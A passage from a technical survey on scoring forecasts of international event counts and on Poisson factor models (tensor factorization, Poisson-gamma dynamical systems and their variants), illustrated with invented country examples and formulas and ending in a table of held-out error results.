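Another remedy is to weight each pair of countries by its share of past events. Suppose one busy pair has 100 events a month and 99 quiet pairs have one each. Model A's forecasts are off by 10 on the busy pair and by 1 on each quiet pair, while model B's are off by 20 and 0.8. Model B has the lower unweighted average error (0.99 against 1.09), but model A has the lower weighted average error (5.5 against 10.4). The weighted score mostly measures how well a model forecasts events involving a few powerful or embattled countries.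 That may be what a political scientist wants, but researchers should report both scores.

The weights must come from the training period, because weights taken from the test counts change the best forecast. Gneiting's paper covers squared error multiplied by $y$, for which the best forecast is $E[Y^2]/E[Y]$ rather than the mean $E[Y]$. In the 0-or-10 example, the best forecast rises from 6 to 10.

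Mittermaier and colleagues used a similarly empty data set, in which about 99% of entries were zero. Each year, their main model's average CRPS differed from the best baseline's only in the second or third decimal place. To judge how much such differences mean, they simulated deaths with the same share of zeros as the real data, made near-perfect forecasts of them, and replaced some of the correct warnings with forecasts of zero. Each 10% of warnings replaced raised the CRPS by 0.018 to 0.027. The main model's real lead over the best baseline averaged 0.007, which corresponds to roughly 3% or 4% of warnings. It also beat every baseline on the CRPS in all six test years, which is better evidence than the simulation that its lead wasn't luck.

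Ranking the models country by country gave different results. On the CRPS, their main model came fifth of six when they averaged its rank over all countries, and first when they kept only countries and years with deaths. In countries without any deaths, baselines that forecast only zeros were exactly right, while their model always assigned a small probability to violence and came last. But keeping only the violent cases selects by outcome, which favors models that forecast counts that are too high, as does measuring error only on non-zero entries. The ranking over violent cases is therefore meaningful only alongside the score for all cases.

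### Baselines

A forecasting model should at least beat a few rules that can each be written in one line of code. The simplest are to forecast zero for every entry, to repeat the last observed value, and to use each pair's average so far. In the next table, Arvia's fights against Belmar number 0 in January and 12 in February, as in the earlier invented data, and then decline. Each forecast uses only the months before it.

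| Month | Count | All zeros | Last value | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| March | 9 | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| April | 2 | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| May | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5.75 |
| **Absolute error** | | 6.00 | **5.75** | 6.19 |
| **Relative error** | | **0.75** | 1.01 | 1.32 |
| **Squared error** | | 57.5 | 50.8 | **50.1** |

Each rule scores best on one measure, so a paper that reports only one baseline and one measure can make its model look better than it is. All three rules miss the February outbreak by the full 12 and differ only in their forecasts after it.

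Which rule scores better also changes from year to year. In the VIEWS data for whole countries, repeating the last value had an average CRPS of 9.5 for 2019, against 23.0 for all zeros. For 2023, the averages were 679 and 53.5. The value repeated for 2023 came from October 2022, when the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region was at a peak. A truce followed in November, which is probably why the forecast scored so badly.

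Hegre and colleagues found that using a country's past 12 monthly values as the forecast distribution gave a tougher baseline. Its average CRPS over six years was 49.4, against 56.8 for all zeros and 158 for the last value (lower is better). On a grid of small map cells, where more than 99% of values are zero, the same method did worse than all zeros, scoring 0.51 against 0.45.

Calculating an information rate for each pair's average requires a distribution around that average. Schein and colleagues' later study assumes a Poisson distribution with one constant rate per country pair, fitted to the visible time steps, and reports each model's gain over that baseline. Because the baseline rate is constant, the gain shows how well a model captures change over time, but not whether it would beat a forecast that repeats the last value or last year's counts. A plain Poisson baseline also fits bursty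 data poorly, and a negative binomial one would be harder to beat.

Subtracting the baseline's score preserves the ranking of models on the same entries, but dividing by it can give forecasters a reason to report something other than what they believe. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. They also warn against comparing scores from different sets of cases, because some periods are easier to forecast. Mittermaier and colleagues found that the average CRPS of most forecasts tracked the number of deaths in each year almost perfectly.

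### Calibration

A forecast is calibrated if events that it gives a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time. This can fail even when a model beats its rivals. The usual check is the probability integral transform, which locates each observed count within its forecast distribution. Because counts come in steps, researchers add a random element:

$$u = F(y - 1) + v\,[F(y) - F(y - 1)],$$

where $v$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $F(-1) = 0$. If the forecasts are calibrated, the values of $u$ spread evenly between 0 and 1 and their histogram is flat. A U shape means that the forecast distributions are too narrow, and a hump means that they are too wide.

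For the pair with a mean of 2 and a variance of 114, a Poisson forecast gives a 14% probability to a count of zero. But 87% of months have a count of zero, so 87% of the values of $u$ fall below 0.14. Most of the remaining values, which come from the bursts, lie close to 1.

A histogram over the whole tensor can hide such failures. When a model gives zero a probability of 0.99 and the count is 0, $u$ is 0.99 times the random number $v$. In a tensor that is 99% zeros, such values make up nearly all of the histogram, so it looks flat for almost any model. Researchers should draw separate histograms for active and quiet pairs, grouped by past activity.

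Calibration alone isn't enough. One VIEWS baseline gives every country the same distribution, drawn from 20 years of world data. Hegre and colleagues expect it to be well calibrated globally and very poor for individual countries. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, separate the two qualities. They split the average CRPS into miscalibration, the ability to tell cases apart, and the uncertainty of the outcomes themselves:

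$$\overline{\text{CRPS}} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

The VIEWS baseline would have little miscalibration and no discrimination between countries.

### Scoring the forecasts that matter in a crisis

For early warning, failing to foresee a surge usually costs more than a false alarm. The error on non-zero entries tries to reflect this, but it rewards forecasting a surge every month. *Distributional Forecasting of EU Asylum Applications with Dynamic Multivariate Count Models* (2026) uses a better tool, called the pinball loss, alongside the log score and the CRPS. Each model reports the value $q$ that it expects the count to stay below with probability 0.95, and pays

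$$L(q, y) = \begin{cases} 0.95\,(y - q) & \text{if } y \ge q, \\ 0.05\,(q - y) & \text{if } y < q. \end{cases}$$

Each unit by which the count exceeds $q$ adds 19 times as much to the loss as each unit by which it falls short. The loss remains proper, because the expected loss is lowest when $q$ is the 95th percentile of the model's own forecast. If Arvia has a 2% chance of 100 fights and otherwise none, the best $q$ is 0, but at a 10% chance it is 100. The asylum study also averages the loss over a range of high percentiles, so the result doesn't depend on one threshold.

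For event counts, this score would show whether a model gives a high enough value for months in which a quiet pair might see a surge. It needs many test months to be reliable, since a 95% value should be exceeded at most once in 20 months. A benchmark that tests forecasts on only the last two time steps doesn't have enough months for any single pair, and pooling pairs only partly helps because their surges often coincide.

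## Poisson factor models and how they predict

Researchers test Poisson factor models on GDELT and ICEWS counts more often than any other kind of model. These models treat each count as a draw from a Poisson distribution whose mean is the sum of contributions from a few dozen hidden patterns, such as a regional war or a round of talks. Early versions find the patterns but have no rule for predicting how active each one will be next month. Later versions add such a rule, and their forecasts depend heavily on its details.

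### Patterns of senders, receivers, actions and months

Schein and colleagues introduced Bayesian Poisson tensor factorization in 2015. Its mean for the number of actions of type $a$ that country $i$ takes toward country $j$ in month $t$ is

$$\mu_{ijat} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} s_{ik}\, r_{jk}\, c_{ak}\, \theta_{tk}.$$

Each $k$ is one hidden pattern, or component. The factors measure how strongly country $i$ acts as a sender in the component ($s_{ik}$), how strongly country $j$ acts as a receiver ($r_{jk}$), how typical action $a$ is of the component ($c_{ak}$), and how active the component is in month $t$ ($\theta_{tk}$). All the factors are positive, so one component cannot cancel events added by another. The table gives invented factors for the two countries at war in the earlier example.

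| Factor | War component | Diplomacy component |
|---|---|---|
| Arvia as sender | 2 | 1 |
| Belmar as sender | 1.5 | 1 |
| Arvia as receiver | 2 | 1 |
| Belmar as receiver | 2 | 1 |
| Fight | 1 | 0 |
| Consult | 0.1 | 1 |
| January | 0.1 | 1 |
| February | 3 | 1 |

In February, the war component contributes 2 × 2 × 1 × 3 = 12 to the mean for Arvia's fights against Belmar, and the diplomacy component contributes nothing. In January, the war component contributes 0.4. The mean for Arvia's consultations with Belmar in February is 1.2 + 1 = 2.2. Both components contribute to it because wars also produce some talks.

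Fitted to ICEWS for 1995 to 2012, the model produced a component made up mostly of the United States, Afghanistan and Pakistan. Its time factor is largest in October 2001, when the invasion of Afghanistan began, and rises less sharply in August 1998, when the United States fired missiles at bases in Afghanistan. Another component, from weekly GDELT counts, links Ecuador, Britain and Sweden in June 2012. Schein and colleagues had to search the web for those countries and that date to learn that the cause was Julian Assange's request for asylum in Ecuador's London embassy. People therefore label the components by looking up their countries and dates.

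The model is Bayesian because it starts from a prior distribution for every factor. The prior is a gamma distribution, $\text{Gam}(a, b)$, with shape $a$, rate $b$, mean $a/b$ and variance $a/b^2$. Schein and colleagues set the shape to 0.1, which puts most of the probability near zero and leaves a long tail. More than half the draws from this prior are below 1% of its mean, so a typical country has almost no weight in most components.

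The prior also keeps factors from getting stuck at zero, as they can in older methods. Those methods repeatedly multiply each factor by a correction, so a factor that reaches exactly zero stays there. Factors reach zero easily when nearly all the data are zeros. With the gamma prior, a factor's estimate is roughly the number of events that belong to it, plus 0.1, divided by the number expected from the other factors, so it never reaches zero.

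Schein and colleagues also recommend predicting with each factor's geometric mean, the exponential of its average logarithm, instead of its ordinary mean. The choice hardly matters for a factor with a shape of 10, whose geometric mean is 9.5 if its ordinary mean is 10. But for a factor with no events, and therefore a shape of 0.1, the geometric mean is about 3,400 times smaller than the ordinary mean. Using it moves forecasts for quiet entries toward zero. As the previous section explained, this can lower mean absolute error, so the adjustment may improve a score without making the mean more accurate.

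### Why the zeros cost almost nothing

A tensor with 268 million entries looks too large for a model that treats every entry separately. Poisson factorization avoids most of the work because of the form of its log probability. Apart from a constant, this is

$$\sum_{i,j,a,t} y_{ijat}\log \mu_{ijat} \;-\; \sum_{i,j,a,t}\mu_{ijat}.$$

Entries with a count of zero drop out of the first sum. The second sum covers every entry, but it breaks into products of totals:

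$$\sum_{i,j,a,t}\mu_{ijat} = \sum_{k}\Big(\sum_i s_{ik}\Big)\Big(\sum_j r_{jk}\Big)\Big(\sum_a c_{ak}\Big)\Big(\sum_t \theta_{tk}\Big).$$

For the ICEWS tensor, each component has 249 + 249 + 20 + 216 = 734 factors to add up, so with 50 components the second sum takes about 37,000 additions. The first sum takes about 75 million steps, one for each component at each of the 1.5 million non-zero entries. Going through every entry, including the zeros, would take 13.4 billion steps.

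The fitting procedure uses the same shortcut. It splits each observed count among the components in proportion to their contributions to the mean. In the invented example, the war component supplies 1.2 of the 2.2 consultations expected in February, so each recorded consultation is assigned to that component with probability 55%. A count of zero needs no splitting. Once every event has been assigned to a component, the remaining updates only require adding up events.

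The shortcut works because the mean is a sum of positive products. Many older time-series models for counts use the exponential of a sum, which lets the hidden factors be negative and follow a normal distribution. The total of the means then no longer splits into a few products, so the computer has to process the zero counts too. Schein and colleagues say they built their later dynamic models entirely from positive quantities for this reason.

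### Communities, topics and regimes

Tensor factorization repeats itself. If Latin American countries consult one another and also impose sanctions on one another, the model needs two components, each with its own list of the same senders and receivers. Bayesian Poisson Tucker decomposition, which Schein and colleagues published in 2016, learns the groups of countries once and reuses them:

$$\mu_{ijat} = \sum_{c,d,k,r} m_{ic}\, m_{jd}\, \phi_{ak}\, \psi_{tr}\, \lambda_{cdkr}.$$

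Here $m_{ic}$ measures how strongly country $i$ belongs to community $c$, $\phi_{ak}$ how strongly action $a$ belongs to topic $k$, and $\psi_{tr}$ how well regime $r$ describes month $t$. Each number $\lambda_{cdkr}$ in the core is the rate at which community $c$ takes actions of topic $k$ toward community $d$ under regime $r$. A country can belong to several communities. Venezuela, for example, acts partly as a member of OPEC, the group of oil exporters, and partly as a member of a Latin American trade association.

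A model fitted to ICEWS data from 1995 to 2000 allowed up to 50 communities, 8 topics and 3 regimes. Its priors shrink the weights of unneeded components toward zero, and 20 communities and 6 topics kept weights clearly above zero. The topics range from verbal cooperation to material conflict and resemble CAMEO's four groups, although the model's input does not order the action types. The United States and China each formed a community alone, while Russia shared one with Belarus. One regime outweighed the other two, so the model represented those six years as nearly unchanging.

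With 20 communities, 6 topics and 3 regimes, the core has 20 × 20 × 6 × 3 = 7,200 rates, and the whole model for 72 months has about 12,500 parameters. A tensor factorization with the same number of parameters can have only 22 components. Such a factorization is a restricted Tucker model in which each community, topic and regime appears in only one nonzero core rate.

### Why neither model can forecast alone

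Both models give each month's factors a prior that is independent of every other month's. Shuffling the months before fitting would therefore not change the patterns the models find or how well they fit, even though the order of events matters most to a forecaster.

To forecast March, either model must take that month's factors from the prior, because it has no data for March. In tensor factorization, the prior mean is the same for every component. If that mean is 1, the war component in the invented example contributes 2 × 2 × 1 × 1 = 4 fights in March, even if the war ended years before.

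This is why the tests give both models part of the data from each test month. To make real forecasts with either model, a researcher could fit a separate time series model to its estimated monthly factors. The dynamic models estimate the factors and how they change over time together, so the data on each month can improve the estimates for neighboring months.

### Independent gamma chains

The simplest of the dynamic models comes from Acharya, Ghosh and Zhou (2015), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Factor Analysis for Dynamic Count Matrices*, who applied it to political speeches, research abstracts and piano music. Its name is gamma process dynamic Poisson factor analysis, or GP-DPFA. It describes a table with one row for each thing counted and one column for each time step. For event data, a row $v$ is usually a pair of countries:

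$$y_v^{(t)} \sim \text{Pois}\Big(\sum_k \lambda_k\, \phi_{vk}\, \theta_k^{(t)}\Big), \qquad \theta_k^{(t)} \sim \text{Gam}\big(\theta_k^{(t-1)},\, c\big).$$

The symbol ~ means that the left side is a random draw from the distribution on the right. The factor $\phi_{vk}$ is the share of component $k$'s events that fall in row $v$, so these shares sum to 1 over all rows. The factor $\lambda_k$ is the component's overall weight.

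The second formula is the new part. A component's activity in one step becomes the shape of the gamma distribution for the next, so its expected value is $\theta_k^{(t-1)}/c$. Repeating this $s$ times from the last observed step $T$ gives the forecast

$$E\big[\theta_k^{(T+s)}\big] = \frac{\theta_k^{(T)}}{c^{\,s}}.$$

If $c$ is 1, the model forecasts that each component will stay at its latest level. If $c$ is 1.25, forecast activity falls by 20% a step, to 51% of its starting level after three steps. If $c$ is 0.8, forecast activity nearly doubles in three steps. The model estimates $c$ from the training data, and Acharya and colleagues propose holding it fixed when forecasting.

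All components share the same $c$, so the forecast shrinks the components for a fading crisis and a permanent alliance at the same rate. Components also don't affect each other, so an attack can't raise the forecast for the mediation that usually follows.

*A Comparative Study of Gamma Markov Chains for Temporal Non-Negative Matrix Factorization* (Filstroff, Gouvert and colleagues, 2020) shows that the chain also has no stable long-run distribution for any value of $c$. Activity dies out when $c$ is above 1 and grows without limit when $c$ is below 1. When $c$ equals 1, the expected activity stays constant, but the variance grows by the same amount at every step. For example, a component that starts at 12 has a standard deviation of 3.5 after one step and 12 after twelve steps. This instability does less harm when filling gaps between known months than when forecasting a year ahead.

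### Components that excite one another

The Poisson-gamma dynamical system, or PGDS, lets activity pass between components. Schein and colleagues published it in 2016:

$$y_v^{(t)} \sim \text{Pois}\Big(\delta \sum_k \phi_{vk}\,\theta_k^{(t)}\Big), \qquad \theta_k^{(t)} \sim \text{Gam}\Big(\tau_0 \sum_{l} \pi_{kl}\,\theta_l^{(t-1)},\; \tau_0\Big).$$

Here $\delta$ is the scale factor described earlier, held constant over time. The transition weight $\pi_{kl}$ is the share of component $l$'s activity that component $k$ can expect to receive at the next step. The weights form a square matrix $\Pi$ with one column for each component that sends activity. Each column adds up to 1. Because $\tau_0$ appears in both the shape and the rate, it cancels out of the mean:

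$$E\big[\theta^{(t)} \mid \theta^{(t-1)}\big] = \Pi\,\theta^{(t-1)}.$$

Engineers have long used the same rule in the linear dynamical system, which adds normally distributed noise. Its usual fitting method takes time proportional to the cube of the number of series, and a year of GDELT contains about 9,000 series, one for each pair of countries with enough events to keep. The time needed to fit the PGDS grows with the number of non-zero counts.

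Its prior also ties the transition weights to each component's overall weight, so a component with a small weight receives little activity from the others and stays mostly inactive. The researchers could therefore allow 100 components, and the model would shut down any that weren't needed.

When the model was fitted to daily GDELT counts for 2003, its most heavily weighted component peaked in March and April, during the invasion of Iraq. The second-heaviest involves Israel, the Palestinians, the United States and Afghanistan, and becomes more active after April. Another is almost inactive except in August, when the Six-Party Talks on North Korea began. Under the transition matrix, activity in all ten of the heaviest components moves toward the top two. Schein and colleagues interpret this as the media turning briefly to other events and then returning to Iraq and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict.

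### Forecasting several steps ahead

Suppose $\theta^{(T)}$ is the activity at the last observed step. The expected activity one step later is $\Pi\theta^{(T)}$. To go a second step, apply the same rule to an activity that is still uncertain and average over it. Since the rule is linear, the average passes straight through:

$$E\big[\theta^{(T+2)}\big] = \Pi\,E\big[\theta^{(T+1)}\big] = \Pi^2\,\theta^{(T)}.$$

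Continuing in this way, the forecast mean for row $v$ after $s$ steps is

$$E\big[y_v^{(T+s)}\big] = \delta \sum_k \phi_{vk}\,\big(\Pi^s\theta^{(T)}\big)_k.$$

Take an invented system with a war component at 10 and a diplomacy component at 2, and let $\delta$ be 1. Each month the war keeps 70% of its activity and passes 30% to diplomacy. Diplomacy keeps 90% and passes 10% to the war. In matrix form,

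$$\Pi = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.1 \\ 0.3 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \theta^{(T)} = \begin{pmatrix} 10 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

After one month, the expected war activity is 0.7 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.2, and the expected diplomacy activity is 0.3 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.8. Each row combines a pair of countries with an action type. Arvia's fights against Belmar make up half of the war component's events, and Arvia's consultations with Corda make up 40% of the diplomacy component's events.

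| Months ahead | War activity | Diplomacy activity | Total | Arvia fights Belmar | Arvia consults Corda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 12 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 12 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 12 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| 12 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 12 | 1.5 | 3.6 |

The gap between the war's activity and its long-run level of 3 shrinks by 40% each month. After a year, the forecast retains only the total, with almost no trace of which component was active at the start.

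### The total never falls

The total stays at 12 because the columns of $\Pi$ add up to 1. Adding the expected activity of all components gives

$$\sum_k E\big[\theta_k^{(t)}\big] = \sum_k\sum_l \pi_{kl}\,\theta_l^{(t-1)} = \sum_l \theta_l^{(t-1)}\sum_k \pi_{kl} = \sum_l \theta_l^{(t-1)}.$$

Each component's shares over the rows also add up to 1, so the expected number of events in the whole data set is $\delta$ times this total. If a war doubles the estimated total, the model forecasts double the usual number of events for every later month. The extra activity can move to other components, but the forecast total can't fall. In the example, consultations rise from 0.8 to 3.6 a month partly because talks follow wars and partly because the war's activity has to move to some other component.

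The same thing happens in the model of GDELT for 2003. After the August talks on North Korea, activity spreads to the components for Iraq and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, which raises the forecasts for those places. Conversely, when a forecast starts from a lull, the model predicts that the lull will continue everywhere.

The effect is small when the forecast covers only two days and steady components account for most of the events. It would matter more in a forecast of the year after a large crisis.

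The model keeps the total constant because the method that Schein and colleagues used to fit it needs columns of weights that add up to 1. There is no reason in international relations for the total to stay constant. In a linear dynamical system, the columns can add up to other values. If they added up to 0.8, the total would fall by 20% a step.

Filstroff and colleagues propose a chain from the older time-series literature that returns to a normal level. At each step, it keeps a random fraction of the previous activity and adds a fresh gamma-distributed amount. If $\rho$ is the average fraction kept, the expected value is

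$$E\big[\theta^{(t)} \mid \theta^{(t-1)}\big] = \rho\,\theta^{(t-1)} + (1-\rho)\,\bar\theta,$$

where $\bar\theta$ is the long-run mean. A component at 12 with a usual level of 3 and $\rho = 0.6$ has forecasts of 8.4, 6.2 and 4.9 for the next three steps. That looks like a more natural path for a crisis, though the chain scored about the same as its rivals in their tests. Their version treats every component separately, so it can't express that one crisis leads to another.

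### How gamma noise spreads the counts

The gamma draws supply the extra variance that a plain Poisson model lacks. Consider a row that belongs to a single component, and let $m$ be the component's expected activity at the next step. The row's expected count is $\delta\phi m$. Adding the two sources of variance, as for the negative binomial earlier, gives

$$\text{Var}(y) = \delta\phi m + \frac{(\delta\phi)^2 m}{\tau_0}, \qquad \frac{\text{Var}(y)}{E(y)} = 1 + \frac{\delta\phi}{\tau_0}.$$

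The count follows a negative binomial distribution with shape $\tau_0 m$. In the example, Arvia's fights with Belmar have a share of 0.5, so the variance-to-mean ratio for next month is 1.5 when $\delta$ and $\tau_0$ both equal 1. Lowering $\tau_0$ to 0.05 raises the ratio to 11. Schein and colleagues fixed $\tau_0$ at 1 in the PGDS, but a larger estimate of $\delta$ and smaller activities can give the same result.

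The ratio depends on the row's share of its component. A pair of countries with a thousandth of the events in a component gets a ratio of 1.001 at the first setting and 1.02 at the second, so its counts are practically Poisson. If its counts jump while the rest of the component stays steady, the model can only fit the jump by giving that pair its own component. With 100 components and thousands of pairs, it can't do that for many pairs.

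All rows in a component share the same gamma draw, so their counts rise and fall together. This is how the models represent coalitions and the spread of a crisis from one pair to another. Each further forecast step adds more noise. For a component that passes activity only to itself, the ratio after $s$ steps is $1 + s\delta\phi/\tau_0$, so the ratio of 1.5 for next month grows to 7 after a year.

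A forecaster who needs the whole distribution can simulate this process. Each simulation starts from a plausible value of the current activity, draws each later step's activity from a gamma distribution that depends on the step before, and then calculates the Poisson mean of each count. Averaging the Poisson distributions from many simulations gives the forecast distribution. Using only $\Pi^s\theta^{(T)}$ would give the right mean but leave out the noise that builds up between the last observation and the forecast date.

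The gamma chain continues bursts more easily than it starts them. Its variance is proportional to its current level, so a component close to zero usually stays there. If a component's expected activity is 0.01 and $\tau_0$ is 1, the probability that it exceeds 1 at the next step is about one in 450. The model can produce a sudden war between two quiet countries only through such a jump, unless activity in another component tends to raise this one.

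### Estimating the present

A forecast also depends on the estimate of $\theta^{(T)}$, the activity at the last observed step. The PGDS estimates it by Gibbs sampling, which redraws each unknown in turn from its distribution given the current values of all the others. After many rounds, the draws represent the range of values that the data support.

Each round starts by splitting the non-zero counts among the components, as in tensor factorization. The sampler then goes backward through time, drawing an artificial count for each component that carries information from later steps to the one before. Going forward again, it draws each activity from

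$$\theta_k^{(t)} \sim \text{Gam}\Big(y_k^{(t)} + l_k^{(t+1)} + \tau_0 m_k^{(t)},\;\; \delta + \zeta^{(t+1)}\tau_0 + \tau_0\Big).$$

The shape is the sum of the number of events assigned to the component at that step ($y_k^{(t)}$), the artificial count from the following step ($l_k^{(t+1)}$), and the activity expected from the previous step ($m_k^{(t)}$). The number $\zeta^{(t+1)}$ measures how much the later data should count, and the sampler calculates it in advance.

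The artificial count also explains why filling a gap is easier than forecasting. For a missing month in the middle of the series, $l_k^{(t+1)}$ still carries information from the months after it. At the end of the series no later data exist, so $l$ and $\zeta$ are both zero and the mean is

$$E\big[\theta_k^{(T)}\big] = \frac{y_k^{(T)} + \tau_0 m_k^{(T)}}{\delta + \tau_0}.$$

The new activity estimate is a weighted average of the newest data and the previous forecast. Suppose $\delta$ and $\tau_0$ are both 1, the previous forecast was an activity of 20, and 100 events occurred. The new estimate is 60. If 100 events occur again the next month and the component keeps all its activity, the estimate rises to 80. At these settings, a one-month burst moves the forecast halfway to the new count.

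The ratio of $\delta$ to $\tau_0$ determines both the weight on the newest data and how overdispersed the counts are. At a ratio of 20, the latest month gets 95% of the weight. A PGDS that allows for large bursts therefore follows each one closely and carries it into later forecasts, which raises its relative error.

### Components that can switch off

A gamma draw is always positive, so a PGDS component never quite stops. In 2019, Schein and colleagues changed this by inserting a hidden count between each activity and the next. Their Poisson-randomized gamma dynamical system follows the rule

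$$h_k^{(t)} \sim \text{Pois}\Big(\tau\sum_l \pi_{kl}\,\theta_l^{(t-1)}\Big), \qquad \theta_k^{(t)} \sim \text{Gam}\big(\epsilon + h_k^{(t)},\, \tau\big).$$

When $\epsilon$ is 0, a hidden count of zero makes the component's activity exactly zero. This happens with probability $e^{-\tau m}$, where $m$ is the expected activity the component receives. If $m$ is 0.5 and $\tau$ is 1, the component has a 61% chance of being inactive at the next step. It can become active again later if some active component sends it activity.

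For ICEWS, this version produced a component for South Sudan, which the other models did not. South Sudan became independent in July 2011, and the component's activity is exactly zero in 94% of the months before that date and in 83% of all months. Another component, for relations in Southeast Asia, is active throughout, so the model can describe both sparse and continuous activity.

The expected activity is $\epsilon/\tau + \Pi\theta^{(t-1)}$. With $\epsilon = 0$ this is the PGDS rule, and the total activity again stays constant on average, but individual paths differ greatly from the average. For example, if a component at level 3 passes activity only to itself and $\tau = 1$, the probability that it is off after $s$ steps is $e^{-3/s}$.

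| Steps ahead | Expected activity | Probability that the component is off | Average activity if it is still on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5% | 3.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 37% | 4.7 |
| 12 | 3 | 78% | 13.6 |

The mean forecast is 3 at every step, even though the model gives a 78% probability that the crisis will be over in a year. Scoring the whole distribution takes account of this probability, which a score based on the mean leaves out.

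If $\epsilon$ is 1, every component gains $1/\tau$ in expected activity at each step, even if it has long been inactive. With 100 components and $\tau$ near 1, this adds about 100 to the total activity per step. This upward drift has little effect on a fit to past data, because the observed counts limit it, but a forecast has no observed counts to do so. Schein and colleagues suspect that this is why the version with $\epsilon = 0$ scored better in all their tests.

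The model also restores the component weights $\lambda_k$ to the formula for the counts, which the fitting method of the PGDS had ruled out. The expected number of events now depends on the total of $\lambda_k\theta_k$, which can fall after a burst even if the total of $\theta_k$ stays constant, provided that activity moves to components with lower weights. In the earlier example, suppose war has a weight of 1 and diplomacy a weight of 0.5. The expected number of events starts at 10 + 1 = 11 and falls toward 3 + 4.5 = 7.5 as activity moves to diplomacy.

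The hidden counts also make fitting simpler. Every unknown has a known distribution given the others, so the sampler doesn't need the artificial counts of the PGDS. The method no longer needs the columns of $\Pi$ to add up to 1. Schein and colleagues chose to keep that restriction, but a version without it could let total activity fade.

### Transition weights that change over time

The models described so far all use one transition matrix for the entire period. A matrix fitted to data from 2003 averages the months before the invasion of Iraq with those after it. *Poisson-Gamma Dynamical Systems with Time-varying Transition Dynamics* divides the period into sub-intervals of equal length and lets the matrix change only between them.

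The simplest version draws each column of the new matrix from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive numbers that add up to 1. The distribution is centered on the column's previous value:

$$\pi_k^{(i)} \sim \text{Dir}\big(\eta K\,\pi_k^{(i-1)}\big), \qquad \text{Var}\big(\pi_{lk}^{(i)}\big) = \frac{\pi_{lk}^{(i-1)}\big(1-\pi_{lk}^{(i-1)}\big)}{\eta K + 1}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of components, $i$ numbers the sub-intervals, and $\eta$ controls how fast the weights move. With 100 components and $\eta = 1$, a weight of 0.9 typically changes by about 0.03, which suits slow change but rules out most sudden breaks. A second version adds another matrix that mixes the weights within each column, so activity can shift from one component to another. As in the 2019 model, a third version also inserts hidden Poisson counts, which allow larger jumps and more weights near zero.

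A forecast starts from the matrix of the last sub-interval. In the simplest version, the expected matrix for the next period equals the last one, so the forecast is approximately that matrix applied $s$ times. The matrix's columns still add up to 1, so the expected total never falls.

Shorter sub-intervals follow changes more closely but leave less data for estimating each matrix. In the study's ICEWS test, 365 time steps form six sub-intervals of about 61 steps each. With 100 components, every matrix has 10,000 weights, which the model must learn from those 61 steps and from the neighboring matrices. The boundaries also fall at regular intervals, so if a war starts in the middle of a sub-interval, one matrix has to cover both the war and the peace before it. The researchers plan to learn the boundaries from the data.

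### Deeper, switching and negative binomial versions

In the PGDS, the next step depends only on the current one. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Poisson gamma dynamical systems*, stack several layers of components to give the model a longer memory. Each layer has its own transition matrix and also receives activity from the layer above. For the bottom layer, the expected activity is

$$E\big[\theta_t^{(1)}\big] = \Pi^{(1)}\theta_{t-1}^{(1)} + \Phi^{(2)}\theta_t^{(2)},$$

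where the numbers in brackets now refer to layers and $\Phi^{(2)}$ distributes the upper layer's activity among the lower components. With a single layer, the model is an ordinary PGDS. For GDELT in 2003, the bottom layer describes relations among particular countries and changes quickly. The upper layers change more slowly and cover conflicts between whole regions.

The extra layer raises long forecasts. The columns of both matrices add up to 1, so the bottom layer's expected total rises at every step by the total of the layer above. If the bottom layer totals 12 and the upper layer totals 1, a two-layer model forecasts a total of 24 after a year of monthly steps. This growth has the same cause as the drift with $\epsilon = 1$ and should do little harm over one or two steps.

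Other models switch over time among a small set of transition matrices, using one at each time. *A Poisson-Gamma Dynamic Factor Model with Time-Varying Transition Dynamics* (2024) describes this switching version as adapting better to nonlinear dynamics. It would suit relations that alternate between a few states, such as truce and fighting, but it would have no matrix for a state that never occurred in the training data.

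*Nonparametric Bayesian Negative Binomial Factor Analysis* (Zhou, 2016) replaces the Poisson distribution of the counts with the negative binomial. Under a Poisson model, once the components' activities are fixed, one event doesn't make another more likely. In Zhou's model, one appearance of an item can make further appearances of it and of related items more likely. For event counts, this could let a pair of countries with few events have its own bursts without a separate component. The shared gamma noise of the PGDS captures such bursts poorly. Zhou's model treats the columns of the table as having no order in time, so it would need one of the chains above to forecast.

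## Held-out experiments with Poisson factor models

The researchers who built these models also tested them on held-out counts. In most tests, the new model beat the older models the researchers had chosen for comparison. The evidence on forecasting is more limited, because some forecasting tests gave the models part of the data for the month they had to predict, and the others covered only the last one or two time steps of a series.

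### Filling in part of a month

In 2015, Schein and colleagues tested Bayesian Poisson tensor factorization on their two monthly tensors, which cover 18 years each. They set each country's actions toward itself to zero. They trained on a random 80% of the months and tested on the other 20%.

The researchers ranked the countries by activity and hid part of each test month. In half of the tests, the models predicted the counts among the 25 or 100 most active countries from the rest of that month's counts. In the other half, the models saw only the counts among those countries and predicted everything else. In both cases, they used the visible counts to estimate how active each component was that month.

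The two baselines fit the same kind of factors without a prior distribution. One minimizes the squared error, and the other maximizes the Poisson likelihood, so the second differs from the Bayesian model mainly in having no gamma prior. All three models had 50 components, and other numbers of components reportedly made little difference. The table gives the mean absolute error, averaged over three random splits of the months.

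| Hidden counts | Least squares | Poisson, maximum likelihood | Poisson, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICEWS, among the top 25 | 34.4 | 8.37 | **1.99** |
| GDELT, among the top 25 | 52.5 | 15.5 | **8.94** |
| ICEWS, among the top 100 | 29.8 | 10.5 | **0.178** |
| GDELT, among the top 100 | 42.6 | 4.0 | **0.95** |
| ICEWS, all but the top 25 | **0.0066** | 0.0148 | 0.0104 |
| GDELT, all but the top 25 | 0.0435 | 0.0606 | **0.0412** |
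| ICEWS, all but the top 100 | **0.00069** | 0.00110 | 0.00109 |
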